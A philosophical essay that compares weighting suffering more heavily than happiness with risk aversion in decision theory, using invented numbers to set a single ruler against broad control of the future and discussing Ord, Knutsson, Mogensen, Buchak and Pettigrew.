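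One odd result is that a good life may not be better than a life that isn't good. A life with 1 unit of happiness and no suffering is good, and a life with 8 units of happiness and 7 of suffering is neither good nor bad. But the second life scores higher at some rates of weighing suffering against happiness, so the first isn't better. Thornley accepts this result because he finds the alternatives less plausible.

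Thornley's view is not suffering-focused, because he chooses the units so that his range of weights always includes equal weighting. Someone who gives suffering priority could use the same method with weights from 2 to 10.

### Counting only suffering

Strict negative utilitarianism gives happiness no weight, so V = −S. Popper seemed to endorse something like it when he wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, and that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering for everyone. The philosopher R. N. Smart named the view in 1958 and pointed out that anyone who accepted it should destroy the world if they could, because even a violent end would cause less suffering than letting life go on.

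Popper replied that he had never meant it as a test of right and wrong. It was one of three rules of thumb for governments, along with tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Ord concludes that Popper was not a negative utilitarian. Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, considers Ord's account of Popper's views misleading. If Ord is right about the three rules, Popper had a reason to oppose tyrants that did not depend on the importance of suffering.

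Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that the objection gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which weights happiness and suffering equally. Suppose the world has become a paradise without suffering, and someone could painlessly kill everyone in it and replace them with beings whose total happiness would be slightly greater. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right.

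Knutsson finds that harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering. We accept some killing that prevents harm, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, but creating extra happiness doesn't seem a good enough reason to kill anyone. He adds that killing everyone might not reduce suffering in practice. If humans disappeared, more wild animals might suffer, and an AI that wiped us out might create huge numbers of suffering minds elsewhere.

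Even if Knutsson is right, he has shown only that the two theories have similar problems. Someone can reject both because neither rules out killing everyone. His practical argument is also weaker for a single ruler. He limits his discussion to individuals because he thinks the comparison would look quite different for an agent such as a world government. A secure ruler could painlessly end all sentient life within reach and leave machines to stop such life from evolving again. On strict negative utilitarianism, that ruler would do better than any democracy that allowed even a little suffering to continue.

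Knutsson's approach has influenced other critics. In a draft paper, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson agrees that many common objections apply to both traditional and negative utilitarianism, but offers new ones that he thinks apply only to the negative version. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Vinding argues that traditional utilitarianism faces worse versions of these objections too.

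None of this answers another of Ord's objections, which involves no killing. In his example, a world full of love and joy, with no suffering, could lose almost all of its happiness, leaving people with no pleasures except background music and potatoes. You can prevent this without sacrificing anything. If only suffering counts, it doesn't matter whether you do.

### Whether happiness is more than the absence of suffering

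Some philosophers accept that conclusion because they think nothing of value would be lost. On the view that Lukas Gloor calls tranquilism (2017), an experience is as good as it can be for someone if they don't crave any change to it, and it is worse the more strongly they do. A monk who is content to sit quietly is therefore doing as well as someone in ecstasy. This is close to the old view that pleasure is at most the absence of pain. If S is the total amount of craving, the formula is again V = −S.

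Knutsson holds a similar view, based partly on his own experience. He says he has never noticed a feeling that was better than neutral. Even after major accomplishments, he mainly felt relief, sometimes with excitement about what he would do next. He would call a spa visit pleasant, but he would mean that he was free from his usual discomforts.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* finds similar ideas in Epicurus, Schopenhauer and some strands of Buddhism. Schopenhauer thought his present well-being couldn't undo his own earlier suffering. So on this view, a person's pleasure can't make up for their own pain, let alone another person's.

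An obvious objection is that many people report feelings that seem good in themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Dostoevsky, who felt bliss in the moments before his epileptic seizures and said a person could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of it. They suspect he, like Russell, was exaggerating. A tranquilist might say that the bliss was only a state with nothing wrong with it, and that Dostoevsky began to crave it once it was over.

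Knutsson thinks that he and people who report positive feelings may simply disagree about what to call an experience. He doesn't claim they are mistaken, and he is unsure what more anyone could say. But the disagreement doesn't seem to be only about words. If a person who feels perfectly content would still make a sacrifice to feel joy, we need to explain why. Tranquilists can suggest that imagining the joy makes the person discontented, which may sometimes be true. Still, anyone who remembers a joy that was more than relief has some evidence against tranquilism, though such memories are not very reliable.

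### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

We can avoid indifference to the ruined utopia by ranking futures by their suffering first and using happiness only to break ties. This is called a lexical view because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. But it leads to another strange result. Suppose someone in Ord's utopia pricks their thumb on a thorn while smelling a rose, and thinks the smell was worth the prick. If the only way to prevent that prick were to reduce everyone to music and potatoes, the lexical view would require us to do it.

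Few people accept this, so defenders usually limit the rule to severe suffering. On a threshold view, we first compare how much suffering beyond some level of severity each future contains, and count ordinary happiness and suffering only if those amounts are equal. The philosopher David Pearce, for instance, has written that no amount of happiness could justify the horrors of Auschwitz. *Pessimism about the Future* suggests an hour of torture by electric shock as a possible threshold, and argues that it is at least reasonable to think no amount of pleasure, friendship, knowledge or art could make up for such an hour.

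Ord writes that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported any kind of negative utilitarianism, including threshold views. Knutsson complains that Ord makes strong claims without directing readers to work that disputes them. There is at least one counterexample, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who held that goods could not make up for some evils. He discussed the world-destruction objection to his own view in 1955, three years before Smart's paper.

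Mogensen shows how two plausible beliefs can lead to a threshold view. One is that enough tortured lives are worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The other is that enough of these slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones.

If ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones, then a single tortured life must be too. If it were no worse than, say, a million slightly bad lives, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten million billion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the premise. However many wonderful lives there are, enough slightly bad lives would outweigh them, and one tortured life is worse than all of those. So one tortured life outweighs any number of wonderful ones.

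The proof also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that these comparisons are consistent with each other, and that lives unaffected by a choice make no difference to it. Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion. We could avoid it by accepting that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones, or by holding that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh them.

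Mogensen's main worry is that a threshold view seems to favour extinction. Even if it took ten billion tortured lives to outweigh all possible happiness, the future might be large enough to contain them. He cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people. The expected number of tortured lives among them would be below ten billion only if each person's chance of living one were below one in a billion billion.

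Ord objects to threshold views using a sequence of slightly milder pains. Imagine a million people in agony, then a million people in pain that is just noticeably milder, and so on down to a million pinpricks. If each group's suffering is only a limited number of times worse than the next group's, the agony can be only a limited number of times worse than the pinpricks. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 500 steps and each group's suffering is 2% worse than the next group's. The agony is then about 20,000 times (1.02⁵⁰⁰) as bad as the pinpricks, so a million people in agony are as bad as 20 billion pinpricks. If a happy year can make up for one pinprick, 20 billion happy years should be enough to make up for the agony.

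Someone could avoid this conclusion by saying that at some step a barely noticeable difference in pain makes the suffering infinitely worse. *Pessimism about the Future* argues that we can be sure an hour of torture is agonising and an hour with a sore hangnail isn't, even if we can't say where agony begins, just as we can be sure one man is bald and another isn't without knowing exactly how many hairs make the difference. This explains why we can't find the line, but not why crossing it should matter infinitely, since few people think the difference between being bald and nearly bald outweighs everything else.

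The paper also considers splitting the hour of torture into 3,600 separate seconds, scattered across an extremely long and happy life. Many people would choose that life over a painless death, even if they would prefer death to the continuous hour. A defender of the threshold could insist that the scattered seconds are as bad as the continuous hour and that we underestimate their total. A more plausible answer is that torture involves dread, humiliation and despair, which take time to develop. But then whether suffering can be outweighed depends on the kind of episode, and not just on the amount of pain.

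Most people who argue about torture have never been tortured. *Pessimism about the Future* suggests that people who have been tortured might be more likely to accept the threshold, though nobody has tested this. Even they may not remember how bad the pain was. The writer Harriet Martineau, who had severe pain from a tumour, reported in 1844 that she could not recall the sensation a few hours after it passed.

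All this may show that we underestimate agony, but that could be a reason to make S larger rather than to treat agony as impossible to outweigh. The paper also allows that some experiences might be good enough to make up for any amount of suffering. Someone who accepts both possibilities needs another rule for comparing a future of supreme bliss with a future of torture.

Lexical views are also hard to apply when we don't know what will happen. If no amount of happiness can make up for severe suffering, it may seem worth sacrificing every good thing to reduce the chance of torture by one in a trillion. Since every choice changes that chance at least slightly, happiness would almost never affect what we should do. Mogensen mentions this kind of problem, which the philosopher Michael Huemer raised, but sets it aside.

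### Creating happy and miserable people

Many people think it would be wrong to create someone who was certain to be miserable, but don't think we have a duty to create happy people. Philosophers call this the asymmetry in population ethics. In its simplest form, a new life makes the world worse if it is bad overall and makes no difference if it is good overall. A new person with lifetime welfare u therefore adds u to the value of the future when u is negative, and 0 otherwise.

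Suppose a future contains a million new people with a welfare of 10 and one with a welfare of −10. Total welfare is 9,999,990, but under the asymmetry the future's value is −10. Unlike strict negative utilitarianism, the asymmetry doesn't count suffering within lives that are good overall. If the miserable person's pain were spread across everyone so thinly that every life was good overall, the value under the asymmetry would rise to 0.

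One argument for the asymmetry is that people who never exist can't miss the happiness they would have had. But this reasoning is hard to apply to happiness alone. Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's merely possible persons*, note that if existence could be better or worse for someone than never existing, we could easily explain why it is good to create an ecstatic person and bad to create a miserable one. That comparison seems to require that things can be better or worse for a person in a world where the person doesn't exist. If this makes no sense for someone who would have been happy, it also makes no sense for someone who would have been miserable.

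David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. This fits what many people believe about having children, but anyone who doubts the asymmetry will probably doubt Benatar's claim for the same reasons.

A more practical objection is that, on the asymmetry, even one miserable future life would make it better for nobody new to exist. Defenders can reply that this doesn't permit killing, because everyone who already exists still has a claim to a long and happy life. The asymmetry is therefore much less dangerous in this respect than strict negative utilitarianism. Ord also thinks that some people attracted to negative utilitarianism may really be reacting to the idea that we should create more people.

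Evidence about what most people think is mixed. MacAskill described a survey in which people's judgements about creating happy and unhappy lives were symmetrical. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a finding that people wanted considerably more happiness than suffering. They may give suffering extra weight, or they may have imagined the suffering as more intense than the happiness.

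The post also discusses the Very Repugnant Conclusion. In one world, ten billion people each have a welfare of 100, for a total of a trillion. In another, ten billion people are in torment, each with a welfare of −100, and more than two trillion others have lives barely worth living, each with a welfare of 1. The second world has a higher total, so it is better if we simply add up welfare. According to the post, MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his favoured view.

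A fixed weight on suffering doesn't remove the problem. If we double the weight, so that the tormented people's welfare counts as −200, the second world still ranks higher once it has more than three trillion barely good lives. The asymmetry removes the problem because it implies that creating barely good lives can't make up for creating tormented ones. But it also removes most of the value of the best futures, since nearly everyone in them would be a new person.

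### A limit on the value of happiness

Someone can care much more about the worst futures than the best ones without choosing a suffering weight, if they think there is a limit to how good happiness can make a future but no limit to how bad suffering can make it.

Here is an invented formula for such a view:

V = 10H / (10 + H) − S

A small amount of happiness counts almost in full, but no amount can be worth more than 10. Suffering has no such limit, and the formula does not multiply it.

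| Amount of happiness or suffering | Value of the happiness | Value of the suffering | How many times more the suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | −1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5 | −10 | 2 |
| 100 | 9.1 | −100 | 11 |

If we weigh happiness and suffering equally, a coin flip between 100 units of happiness and 100 units of suffering has an average value of 0. With this formula, the average is about −45. The effect grows from tiny for small populations to huge for civilisations that fill the universe. Someone could therefore treat happiness and suffering almost equally in everyday life and still think that the worst futures matter far more than the best. This view comes from how much happiness is worth, although it can look like risk aversion.

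The result also depends on whether we apply the limit before or after subtracting suffering from happiness. Suppose a large future has 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, while a small one has 50 of happiness and no suffering. If we limit the happiness first, as the formula does, the large future is worth 9.1 − 10 = −0.9, slightly worse than an empty universe, and the small one is worth 8.3. If we subtract first, the large future has a net 90 units, which the limit reduces to 9, so it beats the small one, which is still worth 8.3.

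Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to limit the value of happiness before subtracting suffering. Subtracting first also has a strange consequence when a future contains a million galaxies of flourishing people and a million galaxies of misery that cancel out exactly. Adding one utopia around a single star would take that future from worthless to nearly perfect, if a utopia of that size is enough to get close to the limit.

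Another problem is what the limit applies to. If it covers all the happiness in the universe, the happiness of aliens may already have taken the total much of the way there. Suppose it has brought the total halfway to a limit much larger than anything humanity could add. With a curve of the same shape as the one above, each unit of happiness that humans add is worth a quarter as much as the first unit would have been, but suffering still counts in full. For us, this is the same as a fixed weight of w = 4. It seems odd that the value of our happiness should depend on aliens we will never meet. Derek Parfit made a similar objection to theories on which we would have to study ancient Egypt before deciding whether to have children.

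We can avoid this by applying the limit only to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views also have serious problems and can easily favour extinction. If the value of a wonderful future is limited but the badness of a terrible one is not, a small chance of the terrible future can outweigh a large chance of the wonderful one. The lower the limit, the closer the view comes to strict negative utilitarianism.

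Someone unsure which of these views is right might try to average them, but this raises the problem of units again. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine giving equal credence to three views: one with no limits, one that limits both happiness and suffering, and one that limits only happiness. If we set the best feasible future at 1 on all three, the worst is at −1 on the first two and, as before, at −10,000 on the third. The average is 1 for the best future and about −3,334 for the worst.

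We could instead assume that the two views with no limit on suffering agree about how bad suffering is, so we multiply the values on the view with no limits by 10,000. The average for the best future rises to about 3,334, and the average for the worst falls to about −6,667. The worst future now counts only twice as much as the best, although we haven't changed our minds about any of the three views.

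Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is implausible to give the best future the same value on every view. Around the 1920s, astronomers discovered that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using that method would have had to cut the influence of the view with no limits on everyday choices to less than a billionth of what it had been, just because astronomers had found more galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the alternative more reasonable but draw no firm conclusions from it, because there is no generally accepted way to compare values across moral theories.

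## The difference between weighting suffering and avoiding risk

Someone who fears a cruel ruler may think that suffering matters more than happiness, or may dislike gambling with the future. These attitudes are easy to confuse because both can give the worst futures more influence over a choice. Weighting suffering affects how bad we judge a future to be, even when we know exactly what will happen, whereas avoiding risk affects how we choose only when we don't know.

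Suppose a future is certain to contain 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Someone who gives suffering five times the weight of happiness values this future at 90 − 50 = 40. Someone who only dislikes risk values it at 90 − 10 = 80, because the outcome is certain.

### A rule for avoiding risk

People who maximise expected value rank gambles only by their averages. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed an alternative called risk-weighted expected utility, where "utility" means how much a result is worth to the person choosing. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) illustrates it with a choice between a dull but stable job, worth 4, and a risky start-up. The start-up is worth 1 if it fails (a 20% chance), 4 if it does moderately well (50%), 6 if it does very well (29%) and 7 if it is an amazing success (1%). Its average is 4.01, slightly higher than the job's value.

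We can get the same average by starting from the worst result and adding the possible improvements. The start-up is sure to be worth at least 1. There is an 80% chance of gaining at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least another 2 on top of that, and a 1% chance of a final 1:

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

Buchak lets people lower or raise these probabilities before multiplying. A person's risk function, r(p), is the weight they give to an improvement that has probability p. If r(p) = p², an 80% chance counts as 64%, a 30% chance as 9% and a 1% chance as 0.01%. The start-up then scores 3.10, while the stable job still scores 4. Someone who cares more about the best results might have r(p) = √p, which gives the start-up a score of 4.88.

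If a gamble has only two possible results, and p is the probability of the better one, the rule is

score = worse result + r(p) × (better result − worse result)

Two people can therefore agree about how good each result is and how likely it is, and still choose differently.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to avoid risk in this way. *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2020) replies to Rachael Briggs and Richard Pettigrew, who both argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Pettigrew also argued that expected utility theory can capture the preferences of Buchak's cautious people. One way is to count the risk as part of the result, so that a paradise reached by a reckless gamble is worth less than the same paradise reached safely. Even then, disliking the gamble is different from giving suffering extra weight, because the gamble adds no suffering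 to anyone's life.

### A random ruler against broad control

Suppose a randomly chosen ruler has a 90% chance of being kind and creating 100 units of happiness, and a 10% chance of being cruel and creating 100 units of suffering. Broad control would certainly produce 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Here are the scores under four ways of choosing.

| Way of choosing | Random ruler | Broad control |
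|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, expected value | 80 | 80 |
| Suffering counts 5 times, expected value | 40 | 40 |
| Futures worse than zero count 5 times, expected value | 40 | 80 |
| Equal weights, r(p) = p² | 62 | 80 |

Multiplying suffering by 5 lowers both scores equally, because the ruler and broad control bring the same expected suffering. The ruler brings a 10% chance of 100 units, and broad control brings 10 units for certain. Expected happiness is 90 in both cases, so the two tie at 90 − 10w for any weight w on suffering.

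Giving suffering extra weight counts against whichever option has more suffering on average, which was the single ruler in the invented gambles at the start. The extra weight alone is no reason to avoid a wide spread of outcomes.

With r(p) = p², the 90% chance of a kind ruler counts as 81%. A kind ruler is 200 points better than a cruel one, so the random ruler scores −100 + 0.81 × 200 = 62. Broad control stays at 80, because its result is certain.

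The third row uses net-total weighting, which first adds up all the happiness and suffering in a future, then applies extra weight only if the total is below zero. The cruel ruler's future drops from −100 to −500, which lowers the average for a single ruler to 90 − 50 = 40. Broad control stays at 80 because its happiness exceeds its suffering.

Under net-total weighting, how much a victim's suffering counts depends on whether the future is bad overall, which is strange for a view that may sound suffering-focused. The 10 units of suffering under broad control get no extra weight because other people are happy enough to keep the total positive. The same suffering would count five times as much in a future that was bad overall. Happiness would also count five times as much there, so adding one unit of it to a future at −100 raises the score from −500 to −495. Someone who holds this view cares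 much more about whether the whole future is worse than nothing than about who suffers in it.

Net-total weighting also differs from risk aversion. Someone who uses it is indifferent between a certain score of 60 and an even chance of 100 or 20, because none of these futures is below zero. A risk-averse person with the risk function r(p) = p² would value the gamble at only 40 and choose the certain 60.

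Other views about the value of whole futures can make people seek risk. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a view that subtracts suffering from happiness first and then limits how bad the total can be. If the future is already close to that limit, someone with this view might accept a gamble with equal chances of adding a vast amount of suffering and of cancelling out the suffering that already exists. They could accept it without enjoying gambling, because they think a terrible future can hardly get any worse.

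### A case where the two attitudes disagree

Suppose option A produces 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering for certain, while option B has an even chance of producing 100 units of happiness or nothing. Option A might be a democracy that neglects some of its digital workers, and option B a ruler who will either build a paradise or leave the universe empty.

| Way of choosing | Option A | Option B |
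|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, expected value | 50 | 50 |
| Suffering counts 5 times, expected value | 10 | 50 |
| Futures worse than zero count 5 times, expected value | 50 | 50 |
| Equal weights, r(p) = p² | 50 | 25 |

Someone who gives suffering extra weight should choose the ruler here, even though that option is the gamble, because nobody suffers in either of the ruler's possible futures, while somebody certainly suffers in the democracy. A risk-averse person should choose the democracy, because an even chance of paradise gets a weight of only a quarter when r(p) = p². Net-total weighting doesn't favour either option, since neither can lead to a future with a net total below zero.

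This case may be fairly realistic. Neglect could cause much of the suffering under broad control, and many possible rulers would be indifferent rather than cruel. If the main danger from a ruler is an empty universe, risk aversion counts against the ruler, but giving extra weight to suffering counts in the ruler's favour. If the main danger is deliberate torment, both may favour broad control. We can't predict which side a cautious person will take without knowing whether they worry about suffering or about losing a great future.

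### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

The difference matters even more when we compare a possible future with no future at all. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) applies Buchak's theory to longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go well is among our most urgent priorities. Pettigrew assumes that pleasure and pain of the same size count equally. He imagines four possible futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy life.

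| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The long futures each last a billion years, with ten billion people alive at any one time. Pettigrew suggests that most people in the miserable one might be slaves serving a small oligarchy. An oligarchy would count as a single ruler if its members acted as one, but not if they had to bargain with each other.

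The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so someone who maximises expected value should try to prevent extinction. But suppose r(p) = p¹·⁵. The happy future's weight falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the miserable future's weight rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 7 million, nearly five times the happy future's. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely in the same proportion, so in this model a risk-averse person should prefer to make a painless extinction more likely.

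The risk aversion involved is not extreme. Pettigrew describes a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. With this risk function, she would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none about as highly as a guarantee of seeing 35. Without risk aversion, we would have to count suffering about 100 times as much as happiness to reach the same conclusion about extinction.

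Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the moral theory he started from. He remains undecided and isn't urging anyone to act on his result. The result also depends on the numbers. With the same risk function, the verdict reverses once the happy future is between two and three times as good as the miserable one is bad. With a slightly more cautious function, r(p) = p¹·⁶, the verdict holds even if the happy future is eight times as good.

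Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that a cautious person would do better to work directly against whatever might make the future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. If two actions reduce the chance of misery equally, the one that makes a happy or mediocre future more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever your attitude to risk. They add that any realistic attempt to cause extinction would involve something like war or dangerous technology, which could also make a miserable future more likely.

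The reply is convincing as practical advice. Risk aversion gives us a strong reason to stop a cruel ruler from taking over, and it doesn't follow that we should want humanity to end. But the reply doesn't show that Pettigrew ranked his options wrongly, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow that an earlier extinction might be better than a later one if those were the only choices.

They also describe a strange case in which trying to avoid risk leads to more expected suffering. There are two planets, ours and another. Civilisations on both will become utopias worth 100 each, with 70% probability, or dystopias worth −100 each, with 30% probability. Humanity can die out now and leave the other planet alone, or it can wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of working and would let it painlessly prevent civilisation there before dying out itself.

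With r(p) = p², each planet's gamble scores −2 and an empty planet scores 0, so neither gamble is worth taking. A risk-averse person would still prefer dying out now, which scores −2, to waiting for a chance to prevent both gambles, which scores −15.5. Waiting adds a middle result, in which both planets are empty, and this lowers the probability of the utopia from 70% to 35%. Squaring turns that 35% into about 12%, so the utopia loses more weight than the dystopia does.

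Someone who maximises expected value but gives suffering a weight of 3 would also reject each planet's gamble, because 70 − 90 = −20, but they would choose to wait. Waiting halves the chance of the dystopia and scores −10, while dying out now scores −20. This person wants less suffering, and waiting is the best way to get it. The risk-averse person doesn't have that aim, so they can end up choosing twice as much expected suffering.

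### Whose attitude to risk should count

Most people affected by the choice between one ruler and many do not exist yet, and we don't know how they feel about risk. Pettigrew thinks we should still give their likely caution extra weight. He imagines the leader of eight climbers, all roped together, who must decide whether to lead them up a dangerous slope without time to consult the others. All eight agree on how much they want to reach the summit and how bad an injury would be, but three are cautious enough to prefer going down. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. If he is right, even someone who doesn't mind risk should choose cautiously for people who do mind it.

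Kowalczyk and Venkatesh offer the simpler explanation that the leader shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. That would also count against most single rulers, but as an objection to how they took power, and it applies regardless of anyone's attitude to risk.

Appealing to other people's caution has a further problem. Suppose the random ruler governs 100 people, with a 90% chance that everyone gets one unit of happiness and a 10% chance that everyone gets one unit of suffering. Under broad control, 90 people get a unit of happiness and ten people, chosen at random, get a unit of suffering. Each person has a 90% chance of happiness either way. If everyone has r(p) = p², each values their own prospects at −1 + 0.81 × 2 = 0.62, so the total is 62 in both cases.

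Risk aversion favours broad control in the earlier table only because we added up everyone's welfare before applying the risk function. Mogensen argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2022) that respecting people's own attitudes to risk would mean evaluating each person's prospects first and then combining them. He also argues that this method threatens to fail if our choice affects who will exist, as a choice between one ruler and many certainly would. Someone may have good reasons to avoid an all-or-nothing bet on humanity's future, but they can't simply appeal to the risk attitudes of the people who will live in it.

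### Questions that reveal which attitude a person holds

The easiest way to find someone's weight on suffering is to ask how much happiness would make up for 10 units of suffering if both were certain to happen. Someone who answers 50 has a weight of 5, at least for amounts of this size. To check for net-total weighting, we can ask the same question about a future that is good overall and about one that is already very bad overall. If they answer 50 both times, they are giving extra weight to suffering itself rather than to the net total.

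To test for risk aversion, we should leave suffering out. We might ask what guaranteed amount of happiness would be as good as an even chance of 100 units or nothing. An answer of 25 fits r(p) = p², but it also fits the view that the first 25 units of happiness are worth as much as the next 75, which is a judgement about value, not about risk.

A pair of choices can separate these explanations. Suppose one future contains 20 units of happiness, another contains 100, and neither contains any suffering. We first ask whether the person would rather have

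- the 20-unit future for certain, or
- a 98% chance of the 20-unit future, a 1% chance of the 100-unit future and a 1% chance of an empty universe.

Then we ask whether they would rather have

- a 2% chance of the 20-unit future, or
- a 1% chance of the 100-unit future,

with an empty universe otherwise in both cases.

Each time, the person decides whether to swap a 2% chance of the smaller future for a 1% chance of the larger one. Someone who maximises expected value has to make the same choice both times, however much they value the larger future. Someone with r(p) = p² refuses the swap if they would otherwise be certain of the smaller future, but accepts it if the smaller future was unlikely anyway. Many people choose this way, which is a version of the Allais paradox. We can't explain their attitude to risk by how they value the futures.

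Some caution comes from not knowing the probabilities. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes this ambiguity aversion from the wish to avoid the worst outcomes. Suppose we only know that the chance of a cruel ruler is between 1% and 19%. With equal weights, the ruler's average is between 62 and 98. Someone who judges every option by its lowest possible average will score the ruler at 62, the same score that someone with r(p) = p² gave when the chance was known to be 10%. If both were told that the chance is 10%, the ambiguity-averse person would raise their score to 80, but the risk-averse person would keep theirs at 62.

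### When combining the two counts the same worry twice

A person can consistently give suffering extra weight and also avoid risk. If they would need 50 units of certain happiness to make up for 10 of certain suffering, and they also avoid gambles between happy futures, they have a separate reason for each attitude. In the example of the random ruler, with a suffering weight of w = 5 and a risk function of r(p) = p², the ruler scores −500 + 0.81 × 600 = −14 and broad control scores 40.

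Weighting suffering alone produced no gap and risk aversion alone produced a gap of 18 points, but together they produce a gap of 54. The extra weight makes the cruel ruler's future much worse, which triples the distance between the best and worst results and so triples the penalty for risk. A weight on suffering that makes no difference when we use averages can therefore matter a great deal to someone who also avoids risk.

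It is a mistake to count the same reaction as evidence of both extra weight on suffering and risk aversion. Suppose someone says they would accept a gamble between 100 units of happiness and 100 units of suffering, rather than an empty universe, only if the chance of happiness were at least five in six, or about 83%. If they maximise expected value, they weight suffering five times as heavily as happiness. If they weight the two equally, they are very risk-averse, with a risk function of about r(p) = p³·⁸. Either explanation fully accounts for their answer. Combining them would imply that they require a chance of happiness above 95%, rather than the 83% they stated.

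This mistake is especially tempting with net-total weighting, because many people favor that weighting for the same reason they dislike risk, which is that everything might go wrong at once. In the random-ruler example, risk aversion alone puts broad control 18 points ahead, net-total weighting alone puts it 40 ahead, and using both puts it 94 ahead.

People can also build caution into the probabilities. Seth Herd estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a ruler would be truly horrible. If someone's honest estimate is 1%, but they use 10% to be safe and also apply r(p) = p², the higher probability lowers the ruler's score from 96 to 62, moving it from above broad control's score of 80 to below it. Anyone who wants to be cautious in this way should use their honest estimate and account for caution only through the risk function.

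## How much extra weight on suffering changes the verdict

If one arrangement brings both more suffering and more happiness than another, a small extra weight on suffering may not change which is better. We can calculate how much extra weight it would take.

### The break-even weight

Call the expected happiness and suffering under one ruler H₁ and S₁, and under broad control H₂ and S₂. With a suffering weight of w, broad control is better if

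H₂ − wS₂ > H₁ − wS₁

or, after rearranging, if w(S₁ − S₂) > H₁ − H₂. If the ruler brings more suffering, we can divide both sides by the difference in suffering:

w > (H₁ − H₂) / (S₁ − S₂)

The right-hand side is the break-even weight, the number of extra units of happiness the ruler brings for each extra unit of suffering. In the first invented gambles, the ruler brought 4 more units of each than broad control did, so the break-even weight was 1.

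Whatever the weight on suffering, a ruler who brings more happiness and less suffering is better, and one who does the opposite is worse. If the ruler brings less of both, perhaps by leaving most of the universe empty, the formula's verdict is reversed, so a high weight favours the ruler.

### A worked example

The probabilities and amounts below are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from evidence.

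| Result | Single ruler | Broad control |
|---|---|---|
| Best (100 happiness) | 30% | 10% |
| Middling | 65% (10 happiness, 1 suffering) | 89.5% (20 happiness, 2 suffering) |
| Worst (100 suffering) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Expected happiness | 36.5 | 27.9 |
| Expected suffering | 5.65 | 2.29 |

A single ruler is three times as likely as broad control to produce the best future and ten times as likely to produce the worst. The two score equally when the weight on suffering, w, is (36.5 − 27.9) / (5.65 − 2.29) = 8.6 / 3.36, or about 2.6. At w = 2 the ruler scores higher, 25.2 to 23.3, and at w = 3 broad control does, 21.0 to 19.6.

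Under a single ruler, the worst case has only a 5% chance but accounts for 88% of the expected suffering, which passes one of the tests in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* for worst-case dominance. Under broad control, 78% of the expected suffering comes from the middling case.

We can also calculate whether either arrangement is better than an empty universe. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, David Althaus suggests comparing the weight a person gives to bad things with the ratio of good to bad they expect in the future. If the weight is higher than the ratio, they expect the future to be worse than nothing. The ratio here is about 6.5 under the ruler and 12.2 under broad control. Someone with a weight of 4 would therefore prefer broad control but still think the ruler better than an empty universe. At a weight of 8, only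 broad control would be better than nothing, and at 15 neither would be.

### How sensitive the result is

The next table moves probability between the ruler's middling and worst cases and leaves everything else alone.

| Chance of the ruler's worst case | Ruler's expected happiness | Ruler's expected suffering | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.9 | 1.69 | None (the ruler is better at every weight) |
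| 2% | 36.8 | 2.68 | 23 |
| 3% | 36.7 | 3.67 | 6.4 |
| 5% | 36.5 | 5.65 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 36.0 | 10.60 | 0.97 |

Seth Herd guessed that the chance of a truly horrible ruler was 1% to 10%, which covers the whole table. At 10%, broad control is slightly better even for someone who weights happiness and suffering equally. At 1%, the ruler brings more happiness and less suffering than broad control.

Someone who thinks 1% and 10% are equally likely can use the average, 5.5%, because expected happiness and suffering change linearly with the probability. The break-even weight is then about 2.2. Averaging the two break-even weights instead would be a mistake, and it is impossible here because one of them doesn't exist.

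The middling case under broad control, which assumes 2 units of suffering, matters just as much. If voters neglect more digital workers and suffering in this case rises to 4 units, the break-even weight is about 5.5. At 5 units it is nearly 13. At 6 units, expected suffering under broad control is 5.87, slightly more than the 5.65 under the ruler, and the ruler is better at every weight.

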